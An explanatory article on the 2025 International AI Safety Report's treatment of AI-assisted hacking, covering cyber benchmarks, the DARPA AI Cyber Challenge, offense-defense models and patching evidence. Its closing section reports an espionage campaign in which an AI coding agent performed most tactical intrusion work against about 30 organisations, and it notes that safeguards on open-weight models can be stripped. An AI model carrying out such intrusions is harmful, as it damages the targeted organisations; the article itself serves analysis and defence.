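# The International AI Safety Report 2025 on AI hacking and whether it favours attackers or defenders

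## What the January 2025 report found about AI and hacking

In the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, 96 experts from around the world judged that hackers were beginning to use general-purpose AI, and that the resulting risk was growing but still limited. They use "general-purpose AI" to mean AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The judgement appears under the heading "Cyber offence" in the report, which surveys research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. The experts thought the AI systems of the time could do security tasks of low and medium complexity, and they left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

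The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed in November 2023 to support the report. The British government started the process and provided operational support. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the full one on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. They recommend no specific policies.

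The report synthesises existing research, so the numbers in its cyber section are only as reliable as the studies they come from. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, a member of the report's writing group, also co-wrote one of the papers behind the section's main chart, and Percy Liang of Stanford, a senior adviser to the report, co-wrote another.

### How an attack proceeds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Exploiting a vulnerability means using it to gain access or cause harm, and the code that does this is called an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects a system only once it is installed.

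Breaking into an organisation usually takes several steps, together called the attack chain. Attackers first look for weak points in the target. They then gain a foothold, perhaps with a phishing message that tricks an employee, obtain wider privileges, and move from one machine to the next. Finally, they steal data or release ransomware, which locks the victim's files until someone pays. In a ransomware attack, people typically do the early steps by hand, and the harmful software then spreads automatically. Getting in is technically hard, and attempts often fail.

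The experts thought AI could help attackers in two ways, by letting them run many operations quickly and in parallel, and by reducing the knowledge a person needs for individual steps. They considered the second benefit limited. A model can read public information about a target faster than a person can, but that does not make its user an expert, and people still had to build a good deal of specialist knowledge into AI systems to make them effective at exploiting vulnerabilities.

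### The chart of rising scores

The report's main evidence of progress is a chart of test scores from 2024. It includes only the best-performing new model of each month.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | 21% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 79% (o1-preview, September 2024) |
| Cybench | 10% (Claude 3 Opus, March 2024) | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) |
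| OpenAI's high-school-level hacking challenges | 20% | 43% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview are OpenAI models, and the Claude models are Anthropic's. OpenAI designed the o1 series to spend longer reasoning before it answers.

The jump from 21% to 79% is the most striking of the three, and it is based on 14 vulnerabilities in one program. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. For one round, the organisers planted vulnerabilities in Nginx, a widely used web server. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024) used this version of Nginx to test six language models. GPT-4o succeeded on 3 of the 14 vulnerabilities and o1-preview on 11.

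The report's caption describes this as "autonomously detecting" vulnerabilities, which overstates what the models did. Ristea and colleagues gave each model the files that contained the vulnerability, the code of the test program that would run its answer, and the type of memory error it should cause, so the model did not have to search Nginx. They had also patched every other planted vulnerability so that none would distract the model. The model then had to write an input that triggered the error. If it failed, it saw the output of the failed run, criticised its own attempt and tried again, up to eight times in all. This takes skill at reading code, and o1-preview needed only one attempt for five of its eleven successes. But it is a much narrower task than finding an unknown vulnerability in a large program, and an input that makes a program fail under test is not yet an exploit that gives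 an attacker control.

The same paper also contains a lower figure for o1-preview, 64.71%, which can look like a different result. It is the same 11 successes over a different total. The planted vulnerabilities carry numbers up to 17, but numbers 6, 7 and 16 do not exist, and the results cover 14. Eleven out of 17 is 64.71%; eleven out of 14 is 79%. The second is the right fraction, and it is the one in the report's chart. (The report lists the paper under another title, *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security*.)

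The rise in the chart came from one model, o1-preview, which was far ahead of the rest. Its smaller version, o1-mini, managed 2 of the 14, fewer than GPT-4o. A Google model and an Anthropic model, both from October 2024, managed 3 and 2 respectively. o1-preview's successes followed no obvious order of difficulty. It handled all four vulnerabilities that the challenge's documentation rates as hard but missed one that it rates as easy.

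### Cybench and the 11-minute limit

Difficulty ratings were much more informative on the second test in the chart. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. They came from four competitions for professionals between 2022 and 2024 and covered six areas, including cryptography, web security and forensics. Each model worked as an agent, issuing a command on a computer, reading the result and choosing the next command, for at most 15 rounds. It had one attempt and scored only if it found the flag.

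Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each challenge by how long the first human team to solve it had taken in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they predicted the models' results very well. Without hints, at least one model solved 73% of the challenges with a first solve time of 11 minutes or less, and no model solved any challenge with a longer time. This result is the source of the report's statement that unguided models could not solve challenges that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

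Eleven minutes was the fastest competing team's time, so a typical security professional might need far longer. The limit also doesn't measure how long a real intrusion takes, since a capture-the-flag challenge usually isolates one skill. It applied only to models working alone. When Zhang and colleagues split each challenge into smaller questions and led the models through them one by one, GPT-4o solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three attempts and a more flexible command line, solved one that had taken the fastest team 2 hours and 3 minutes.

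The rise from 10% to 17.5% in the chart is an increase from four solved challenges to seven. o1-preview solved four, the same as Claude 3 Opus, although it had the best score of any model on the smaller questions. The International AI Safety Report says that more recent models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview do better, "as expected". On Cybench's main measure, this is true of GPT-4o, which solved five, but not of o1-preview.

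These scores are a poor guide to current models. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small AI model for cybersecurity, reports later runs on 33 Cybench challenges, with three attempts each and up to 300 interactions per attempt. In those runs, the best systems rose from under 20% to above 80% over two years of releases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33. The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because the later limits were much more generous than the original 15 rounds, but a test that most models failed in 2024 no longer separates the strongest ones.

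### OpenAI's own challenges

The third pair of scores comes from OpenAI's internal tests. The report says scores on high-school-level challenges rose from 20% to 43%, but models still struggled with more complex ones. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, which describes its safety work on o1-preview and o1-mini, covers evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rated o1's cyber risk as low.

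OpenAI's result is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence for an outside reader. As Zhang and colleagues point out, OpenAI has not released its challenges, so other researchers cannot readily repeat the test. Google also got a different result. On the company's own capture-the-flag tests, its Gemini 1.5 model did no better than earlier versions, improving only on simple offensive tasks. The report included both results, along with a third group of studies in which better tools and step-by-step reasoning had enabled models to solve established challenges of easy and medium difficulty.

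### Where the 35 minutes come from

Next to the 11-minute limit, the report gives another comparison with people: several models, and pairs of models in which one advised the other, performed about as well as humans who had around 35 minutes per task. This comparison comes from an evaluation of o1-preview by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do unaided, and the tasks were in general autonomy and in AI research and development. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) confirms this, since that later evaluation reused 76 tasks from the o1-preview report as part of a suite for general autonomous capabilities. Most readers will take the comparison for a fact about hacking because it appears in a paragraph on hacking challenges.

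The 35-minute figure is for autonomous computer work in general, so it neither conflicts with the 11-minute figure nor extends it. It is based on people working with a fixed time budget on METR's tasks, while the 11-minute figure is based on the fastest team in a security competition. METR also warned that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the o1 models could do.

### A real vulnerability in SQLite

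All of these tests use prepared targets. The report's best-known example from real software is Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In early October 2024, Big Sleep found a previously unknown vulnerability in SQLite, a very widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) called this the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used real-world software.

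Attackers often look for vulnerabilities similar to ones that have already been patched, and the team thought this suited language models better than an open-ended search. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent each remaining change with its description, asking it to look for related problems that might remain. The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the code, formed a guess, ran test cases in a debugger, and changed course when one failed. It eventually produced an input that crashed the program and a largely accurate explanation of why. The vulnerability it found was only loosely related to the change it had started from.

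The team reported the problem to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so no users were at risk. The International AI Safety Report 2025 says in one place that AI helped to "find and fix" this vulnerability, but the AI only found it.

The usual automatic method for finding such errors is fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. Years of fuzzing SQLite had missed this vulnerability, partly because one common set-up left out the relevant component and another contained an old version of the code. Google Project Zero also tried to find it by fuzzing and had not succeeded after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team called its results with AI "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective.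 The report similarly concluded that AI could help to find vulnerabilities in source code but that traditional methods still dominated.

### Why a network is harder than source code

According to the report's experts, AI did better at finding vulnerabilities in code than at hacking systems mainly because someone who breaks into an unknown network has neither the target's code nor clear feedback on each attempt. Big Sleep had SQLite's full source code and could check each guess at once, and the models in the Nginx test had the right files and a clear signal after each failure. An intruder must discover how the target works while attacking it, forming and testing hypotheses and changing strategy. The work consists of many subtasks, often with no feedback on whether one has succeeded, and a single wrong character in an input can make the whole approach fail. An agent that is right most of the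 time at each step will still rarely complete a long series of steps.

For this reason the experts distinguished between finding vulnerabilities by machine, which several systems had done, and carrying out an intrusion. They wrote that no published system had yet broken into real-world networks and systems by itself. This finding covers only what researchers and companies had made public by the end of 2024, and a criminal group or an intelligence service with a better system would have had no reason to publish it.

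The report's evidence from real attackers was more modest. According to evidence from Microsoft and OpenAI, state-sponsored hacking groups had used AI to translate technical papers, study publicly known vulnerabilities and public protocols such as those for satellite communication, help write and debug scripts, and work on avoiding detection. The hackers used chatbots much as office workers and programmers do, as an aid to work that people still directed. This evidence probably understates how much these groups used AI, since neither company could see what they did with models on their own machines.

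### Doubts about the measurements

The experts did not think that the test scores measured the danger at all precisely, and they gave reasons for error in both directions.

Scores can be too high because a model saw the answers during training. Many tests use code and challenges from public websites, where solutions and tutorials also circulate, and this material may end up in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that, in another collection of challenges, the AI model Claude 3 beat the median human score on a competition's 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. They chose recent challenges for Cybench to avoid this problem, and for most models they found little or no overlap between the training data and the challenges solved. They couldn't tell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the 17.5% in the report's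 chart, because its training data ran to April 2024. The Nginx test is less likely to have this problem, because DARPA's material had only just become public.

The scores may also be too low. One reason is weak elicitation, which means that testers did too little to get a model's best performance. On Cybench, o1-preview often returned an empty answer until the researchers raised its output limit from 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 32,768. The agents also kept only their last three steps in memory. With web search and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, but GPT-4o did worse with search than without it, given the same number of attempts, so no single set-up worked best for every model.

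Tests that count only complete successes can also understate how much a model would help an attacker, because they give no credit for an attempt that a person could finish in a minute. In the Nginx test, GPT-4o once wrote an input that would have worked with a different type of request. On another vulnerability, o1-preview identified the right weak spot but missed one unusual detail of the format. On a third, it refused to continue, which also counted as a failure. An attacker with moderate experience could have used the first two attempts. At the time, people were most likely to use these models by working with them during an attack, but the report's experts found a lack of research on how that would work.

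The experts also noted that few tests covered a complete attack chain or used realistic surroundings, such as a replica of industrial equipment. Researchers also lacked human baselines, which measure how long people need for the same tasks. Cybench's solve times provided a partial baseline, but they covered only winning teams on puzzles. With errors possible on both sides, and no way to tell which was larger, the experts concluded that the speed of progress made it difficult to rule out large-scale risks in the near term. They described the risk they could observe at the time as "limited", but did not offer this as a forecast.

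### The late note on o3

The writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out, OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about it at the front. o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and it outperformed many human experts on some of them. Bengio took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, in particular because using more computing power on each problem improved results. This was expensive, but he saw a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down in R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

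The chart in Bengio's note covers mathematics, abstract reasoning and software engineering, and the note includes no security test results. Bengio inferred the link to hacking from experience. Earlier advances in programming and science had brought new evidence of cyber risk, so o3's advances might too, and the same abilities might also help defenders. He wrote that there was no evidence yet about o3's effects in the real world, and none to confirm or rule out major new risks. He asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their assessments, and a footnote in the cyber section refers readers to his note.

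## Why the report left the balance between attackers and defenders open

Anything that helps an attacker find a vulnerability can also help defenders remove it, so rising test scores did not settle who would gain more from AI. The *International AI Safety Report* considered general-purpose AI likely to tip the balance towards attackers only if it automated the work needed for an attack but not for the matching defence, or if adversaries had the best AI and some defenders did not. The report called the overall effect unclear, although much of what it said about hospitals, power companies and old software suggests that some defenders will lose ground.

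### When AI helps the attack but not the defence

The experts' main example of the automation condition is a vulnerability hidden in hardware. Whoever plants it decides how well to conceal it, and the defender has to search without knowing what it looks like or whether it exists. The experts cite a 2024 paper by Kokolakis, Moschos and Keromytis on using large language models to design such hidden hardware. They also mention Stuxnet, malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities by manipulating industrial equipment. Stuxnet shows that an intrusion can do physical damage, but it relied on vulnerabilities in ordinary software, exploiting four zero-days in Windows (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*). The experts knew of no public evidence that anyone had used AI to automate or escalate such attacks on systems in real use, so the hardware example is an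 argument about what could happen.

AI may find a vulnerability in minutes, but someone still has to test the patch and install it on every affected machine. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attackers' advantage and nine for a defenders' advantage, and asked how AI would change each. One argument for attackers is that defenders need their systems to keep running. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, so administrators have good reason to test updates before installing them. An attacker whose tool fails can often try again. But Lohn also thinks AI could help defenders more here, because attackers are already fast and defenders have more room to speed up, particularly in installing patches.

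AI can also do defensive work that has no equivalent on the attackers' side. The clearest case is when developers find a vulnerability before release, like the one in SQLite, so they can fix it once and no user has to install a patch. The experts thought AI could similarly find vulnerabilities in chips while engineers were still designing them, which would be valuable because chips are hard to patch after they leave the factory.

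The International AI Safety Report 2025 also says that companies had already built general-purpose AI into auditing and debugging tools, but its references for this are weak. One is Amazon's description of CloudTrail, a service that logs activity in cloud accounts. The other is a Meta blog post on HawkEye, which the company's engineers use to debug machine-learning systems. Both tools may be useful to a security team, but neither is good evidence that general-purpose AI finds or repairs vulnerabilities.

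### When attackers have better AI

The experts pointed to whole sectors that might not meet the access condition. Small and medium-sized firms may not be able to afford AI-enhanced defences. Hospitals hold very sensitive data but may adopt new tools slowly, because they have little money for security and run complicated networks of old and mismatched systems. Operators of electricity substations and other infrastructure are cautious about new technology in general and must follow strict rules that don't constrain criminals.

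Of these, only the small firm lacks access in the ordinary sense. A power company may be able to buy the same model its attackers use, but it can't use the model until its engineers and regulators approve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, which makes approval harder where reliability is essential.

NCC Group, a security company, has argued that access to AI favours defenders, who can use the most capable models more easily because they don't have to hide what they are doing. Defenders also report and fix the vulnerabilities they find. This advantage is plausible for a bank with a security team, but a clinic with nobody to run the model would gain little from it. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), some capabilities may favour offence so strongly that even a defender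 with a better model cannot keep up.

The access condition requires only that the best AI is not "equally available to all defenders". Taken literally, it would be met if a single clinic lacked that AI. The experts presumably meant a gap large enough to matter, but they did not say how large, or how many defenders would have to fall behind before the overall balance shifted.

### Old code and the transition period

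Even if AI tools catch most vulnerabilities in new code, organisations will still be running legacy code written before such tools could check it. The experts thought this could create a "critical transition period". Attackers could use AI to search the old code with little effort, while defenders would have to find the same vulnerabilities and patch them, testing each change carefully before applying it to systems in daily use. Organisations that adopt AI slowly would be at the greatest disadvantage.

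The experts did not estimate how long this period would last. Their argument is also strongest if new code is safer. Lohn thinks AI might increase the amount of software to defend, and that a model that has learned an insecure coding pattern might repeat it in many programs. Defenders would then have to deal with new vulnerabilities as well as old ones.

The experts cite Heartbleed as evidence that patching is slow. Heartbleed was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, which many web servers use to encrypt connections. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, potentially including passwords and encryption keys. It had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years when the project announced it and released a patch on 7 April 2014. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet to see how quickly people installed the patch.

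The largest sites reacted to Heartbleed within hours. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites had been vulnerable, but only five still were 22 hours after the announcement, and none of the top 500 were after 48 hours. Among the top million sites, 11.5% of those with encrypted connections were still vulnerable after 48 hours. That share fell to 3.1% by 4 June, mostly in the first two weeks, after which patching nearly stopped. The first attempts to exploit Heartbleed came less than a day after the announcement, and Durumeric and colleagues eventually saw attempts from almost 700 sources.

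Installing the patch was not always enough, because attackers might already have copied a server's private key. Operators also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file used to verify a site's identity. Only 10% of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

None of this involved AI, and Heartbleed was probably one of the easier cases. It was heavily publicized, the fix was simple, and operators patched it somewhat faster than they had dealt with a comparable OpenSSL problem in 2008. The experts said it exposed systems for weeks, which is true of the slower sites, but the biggest ones were patched within a day or two.

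### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not the report's own, makes the importance of installing patches clearer. Suppose a system has n vulnerabilities. Attackers find each one with probability q. Defenders find each one with probability p and write a patch for it, and the organisation installs a fraction d of the patches. The probability that the organisation has closed a given vulnerability is pd, so the probability that attackers find it open is q(1 − pd). If all these events are independent, the chance that attackers find at least one open vulnerability is

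1 − (1 − q(1 − pd))^n

With 20 vulnerabilities, and attackers who find each with probability 0.5, the results are:

| Defenders find (p) | Organisation installs (d) | Chance that attackers find an open vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 100% | 40% |
| 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.7% |

If the organisation installs half of its patches, even a tool that finds every vulnerability lowers the chance only from 99.8% to 99.7%. The chance in the top row is still 40%, even though those defenders find almost twice as many vulnerabilities as the attackers do and install every patch.

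Garfinkel and Dafoe built a closely related model to study what happens when both sides get better at finding vulnerabilities. They assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that no new vulnerabilities appear, and that defenders fix whatever they find. If each side finds a share x of the n vulnerabilities, attackers can expect to find nx(1 − x) that defenders have missed. With 20 vulnerabilities, this is 1.8 when each side finds a tenth, 5 when each finds half, and zero when each finds all of them. In this model, better tools therefore help attackers until each side finds half of the vulnerabilities, and help defenders after that.

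The defenders' later advantage depends on how many patches they install. If they install a fraction d of them, the formula becomes nx(1 − xd), which peaks at x = 1/(2d). The attackers' total therefore never starts to fall if an organisation installs half of its patches or fewer. If it installs exactly half, the attackers' total rises to 10 of the 20 vulnerabilities when both sides find them all.

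The percentages in the example are not the chance of a successful attack, because one open vulnerability is rarely enough for a whole attack chain and defenders may notice an intruder and stop the attack. The example also ignores that vulnerabilities differ in severity and that developers keep adding new ones. The formula leaves out time too, although a late patch still helps and attackers can learn where to look from a patch's announcement.

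The most doubtful assumption is that attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities independently. If they tend to find the same ones, defenders do better. In Lohn's extreme case, the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds and more. A defender with the stronger AI who installed every patch would then be safe from this kind of attack, but in the example, a defender who installed only half would still face a 99.7% chance of one.

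Evidence from before these AI tools is mixed on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model, presented by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which the overlap was 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. But two separate teams found Heartbleed within 12 days of each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searches do, which would favour defenders.

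### An average and the organisations behind it

The example also treats each patch separately, but some organisations install nearly every patch and others very few. Suppose half of them install every patch and half install none. Each organisation in the first group has a 40% chance of having an open vulnerability that attackers find, and each in the second is practically certain to have one, so no organisation faces the average risk of 70%.

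The experts wrote that AI's "ultimate impact" on the balance between attackers and defenders remained unclear. This is best read as a judgement about the long-run average across all attackers and defenders. Their passages on hospitals, small firms and infrastructure concern particular defenders during the transition, and the reasoning in those passages leans towards attackers. Both judgements can be right, but the experts could have separated them more plainly. Lohn likewise found no single answer for the whole field, and an article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues for discussing the balance only for specific operations between specific adversaries.

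*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) focuses on what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They think many weak firms have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes each extra attack cheaper, so these firms lose that protection even if their own systems don't change. In most models of the balance between attackers and defenders, defenders invest more as the threat grows, but Murphy and Stone expect many of these firms to do so only after serious damage.

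This is a strong argument about who is exposed, but it doesn't prove that every small organisation will be worse off. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that many rely on Apple's devices or Google's infrastructure and benefit from those companies' security work. Lohn notes that if AI agents become reliable enough to work alone, they could also do security work that a small firm could never hire people to do.

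Capability, access and speed of repair are therefore separate sources of uncertainty. On capability, the experts had scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but much less evidence on whether AI could test patches and get them safely into use. Access depended on prices, regulators and AI companies' decisions about whom to serve, none of which could be predicted from hacking tests. The evidence was strongest on repair, where years of experience showed that many organisations are slow, though nobody knew how much AI would speed them up. A hospital could learn something about its attackers from a new model's higher hacking score, but it still wouldn't know whether it could use the same model or install its patches in time.

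### The policy dilemma

The experts thought these uncertainties left policymakers with a dilemma. Security researchers study attacks in order to defend against them, so a government that restricts offensive AI research may weaken its own defences, especially if other countries don't restrict it too.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, raise the same problem. Attackers can remove the safeguards and use the models without any company monitoring them. Nobody can recall the copies, and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open-weight models at the time, fits on a USB stick. But these models also give researchers and smaller organisations AI they could never afford to develop. Restricting them might keep good tools from some attackers but also widen the gap between defenders who have access to capable AI and those who don't.

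The experts reported broad agreement on judging open releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. They warned that a long series of small increases could add up to a large one, so they wanted companies or regulators to decide first how much risk was tolerable. Most research on open models had not measured marginal risk.

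Installing patches faster largely avoids the dilemma, since it gives attackers no new ability. Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began notifying the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They did so in two waves to compare notified operators with those not yet notified, and found that notification increased patching by 47%.

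## What changed between the first report and the second

Between February 2025 and February 2026, the most important new evidence about AI and hacking came from a competition between automatic defence systems and from an espionage campaign. The competition weakened the January 2025 conclusion that traditional methods still dominated the search for vulnerabilities. The campaign suggested that the experts' account of state-sponsored hackers using AI mainly as an office aid was out of date. Neither settled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

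### The AI Cyber Challenge final

In August 2025, DARPA announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge final. Nginx vulnerabilities from the same competition had produced the highest score in the January report's chart, but the final was a much harder test. In the Nginx study, the models received the right files and the type of error to trigger. The finalists' systems had to search whole programs, prove that each vulnerability was real, write a patch and decide when to submit it. They ran for about 143 hours, and the rules forbade human help.

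In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the organisers' database and the finalists' code. (They are a different team from the one behind Cybench, and many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.) Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and each had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in open-source programs, some of them used in healthcare. They modelled most of these on old vulnerabilities but wrote them by hand, so that no AI model could have seen the answers in training. Teams earned up to six points for a correct patch and up to two for proof of a vulnerability. They earned less for late submissions and lost points for wrong ones.

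The best-known figures from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) are that AI found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code. These percentages combine the results of all seven finalists, but the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a short supplement between full editions, credited them to "one AI system" in October 2025. They are also out of date. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave 54 vulnerabilities found and 43 patched out of 70. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now carries a correction saying there were only 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%.

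The best single system did considerably worse than the seven together. The table combines DARPA's corrected total with the top two teams' published counts. The winners' counts come from their technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), and those of the runner-up, Trail of Bits, come from its blog post (2025).

| | Planted vulnerabilities found | Patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven finalists together | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
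| Atlantis (first place) | 43 of 63 (68%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |
| Buttercup (second place) | 28 of 63 (44%) | 19 of 63 (30%) |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeated the mistake in the second full edition of the report. Their summary also ranks the system with the 77% score in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. That ranking can't come from this final, which had seven entrants, all machines.

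In its total of 54 million lines, DARPA probably counted a program again each time it appeared in a new challenge. The 24 programs that Zhang and colleagues list add up to just under 10 million lines, leaving out comments and blank lines. One of the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, appeared seven times.

The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, one of which the software's maintainers found and fixed at about the same time. The teams supplied 11 patches for these, all in Java programs and none in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched. DARPA then offered the finalists up to $200,000 each to use their systems on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. The unplanted vulnerabilities are stronger evidence of practical value than the planted ones,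 because nobody designed them for a competition.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but that covers any successful submission, including a verdict on someone else's bug report, so it isn't the cost of finding a vulnerability. According to Trail of Bits, the winning team spent $103,300 on computing and language models during the final, or about $2,400 for each planted vulnerability it found. That excludes the engineers' time. Each finalist had also received $2 million to improve its system over the preceding year.

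### How much of this was AI?

Every finalist combined language models with fuzzing, the usual automatic method for finding vulnerabilities. To see how much the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same challenges for up to six hours at a time. It found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities planted in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall.

The finalists found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to the language models' ability to understand code. Some could be triggered only by input in a complicated format, which random changes almost never produce. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system could also use a recent code change to narrow its search, much as Big Sleep did with SQLite. So by August 2025 traditional methods no longer dominated, at least for programs like these, but the best systems still depended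 on them.

The ranking is a poor measure of which team had the best AI. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and much of the winner's lead came after that. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The patches matter more for the balance between attackers and defenders, because in January 2025 the experts had little evidence that AI could repair software. The finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, but many patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues separately gave Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers, an input that triggered each planted vulnerability and asked it to write a patch. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program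 did, such as a patch to an image library that got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures.

The finalists' accuracy varied widely, from about 84% of patches correct for the winner to only 32% for Theori, which came third. An organisation that installed an incorrect patch without checking it might believe it was safe while the vulnerability was still open. The final therefore showed that AI could automate a good part of the defenders' work, but not that people could stop reviewing it.

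### The debate over slow defenders

Writing patches faster helps defenders only if that step was slowing them down. Murphy and Stone, whose paper on organisations slow to modernise also came out in August 2025, think it usually wasn't. They cite Google Project Zero's figure that software makers met its 90-day deadline, sometimes with one extension, for 96.9% of the vulnerabilities it reported. The longer delays come when customers have to install the fix.

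Their main example is Equifax, an American credit agency. On 6 March 2017, the developers of a web component that Equifax used announced a serious vulnerability in it. Equifax began patching at once and thought it had finished within days, but it had missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax did not shut it down until 30 July. By then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems.

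Murphy and Stone acknowledge that AI could have kept that list and probably caught the forgotten server. They also expect AI review of new code to favour defenders in the long run. Code review works in much the same way everywhere, but every company's network is different, so each company would have to adapt an inventory tool to its own systems and pay to keep it running. The companies that most need such a tool are the least likely to do this.

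They also think organisations will have less time to patch, because AI can help attackers turn a published vulnerability into a working exploit. One of the two had exploited several serious published vulnerabilities within hours, with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is one knowledgeable person's experience, not a measurement, but if it is typical, a company could patch as fast as it did in 2024 and still be in more danger. That strengthens the January report's argument about a transition period.

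NCC Group argues, by contrast, that access to AI favours defenders. But it sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in persuading organisations that spending on defence pays off. Murphy and Stone are also writing mostly about companies that would never have hired NCC Group.

The October 2025 Key Update cited a forecast from the UK National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. The Centre predicts that AI will "almost certainly" make attacks more effective and efficient by 2027, a term it uses for probabilities of 95% to 100%. The forecast doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because the Centre also expects AI to create opportunities for defence, and defences could improve faster than attacks.

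The Key Update argued that an attacker may need only one serious vulnerability, while defenders have to find and patch them all. It added that an attacker usually has to take several steps after that, and defenders have a chance to notice each one. It called the future of the balance between the two "currently unclear", but reported that the time organisations had to deal with a vulnerability after its disclosure had shrunk to only days in some cases.

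### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which AI had carried out most of those steps. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations over the next ten days. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

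Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example from the report, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

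These figures measure effort rather than control. People still decided whether to break into a government agency, and two minutes is enough time to make that decision.

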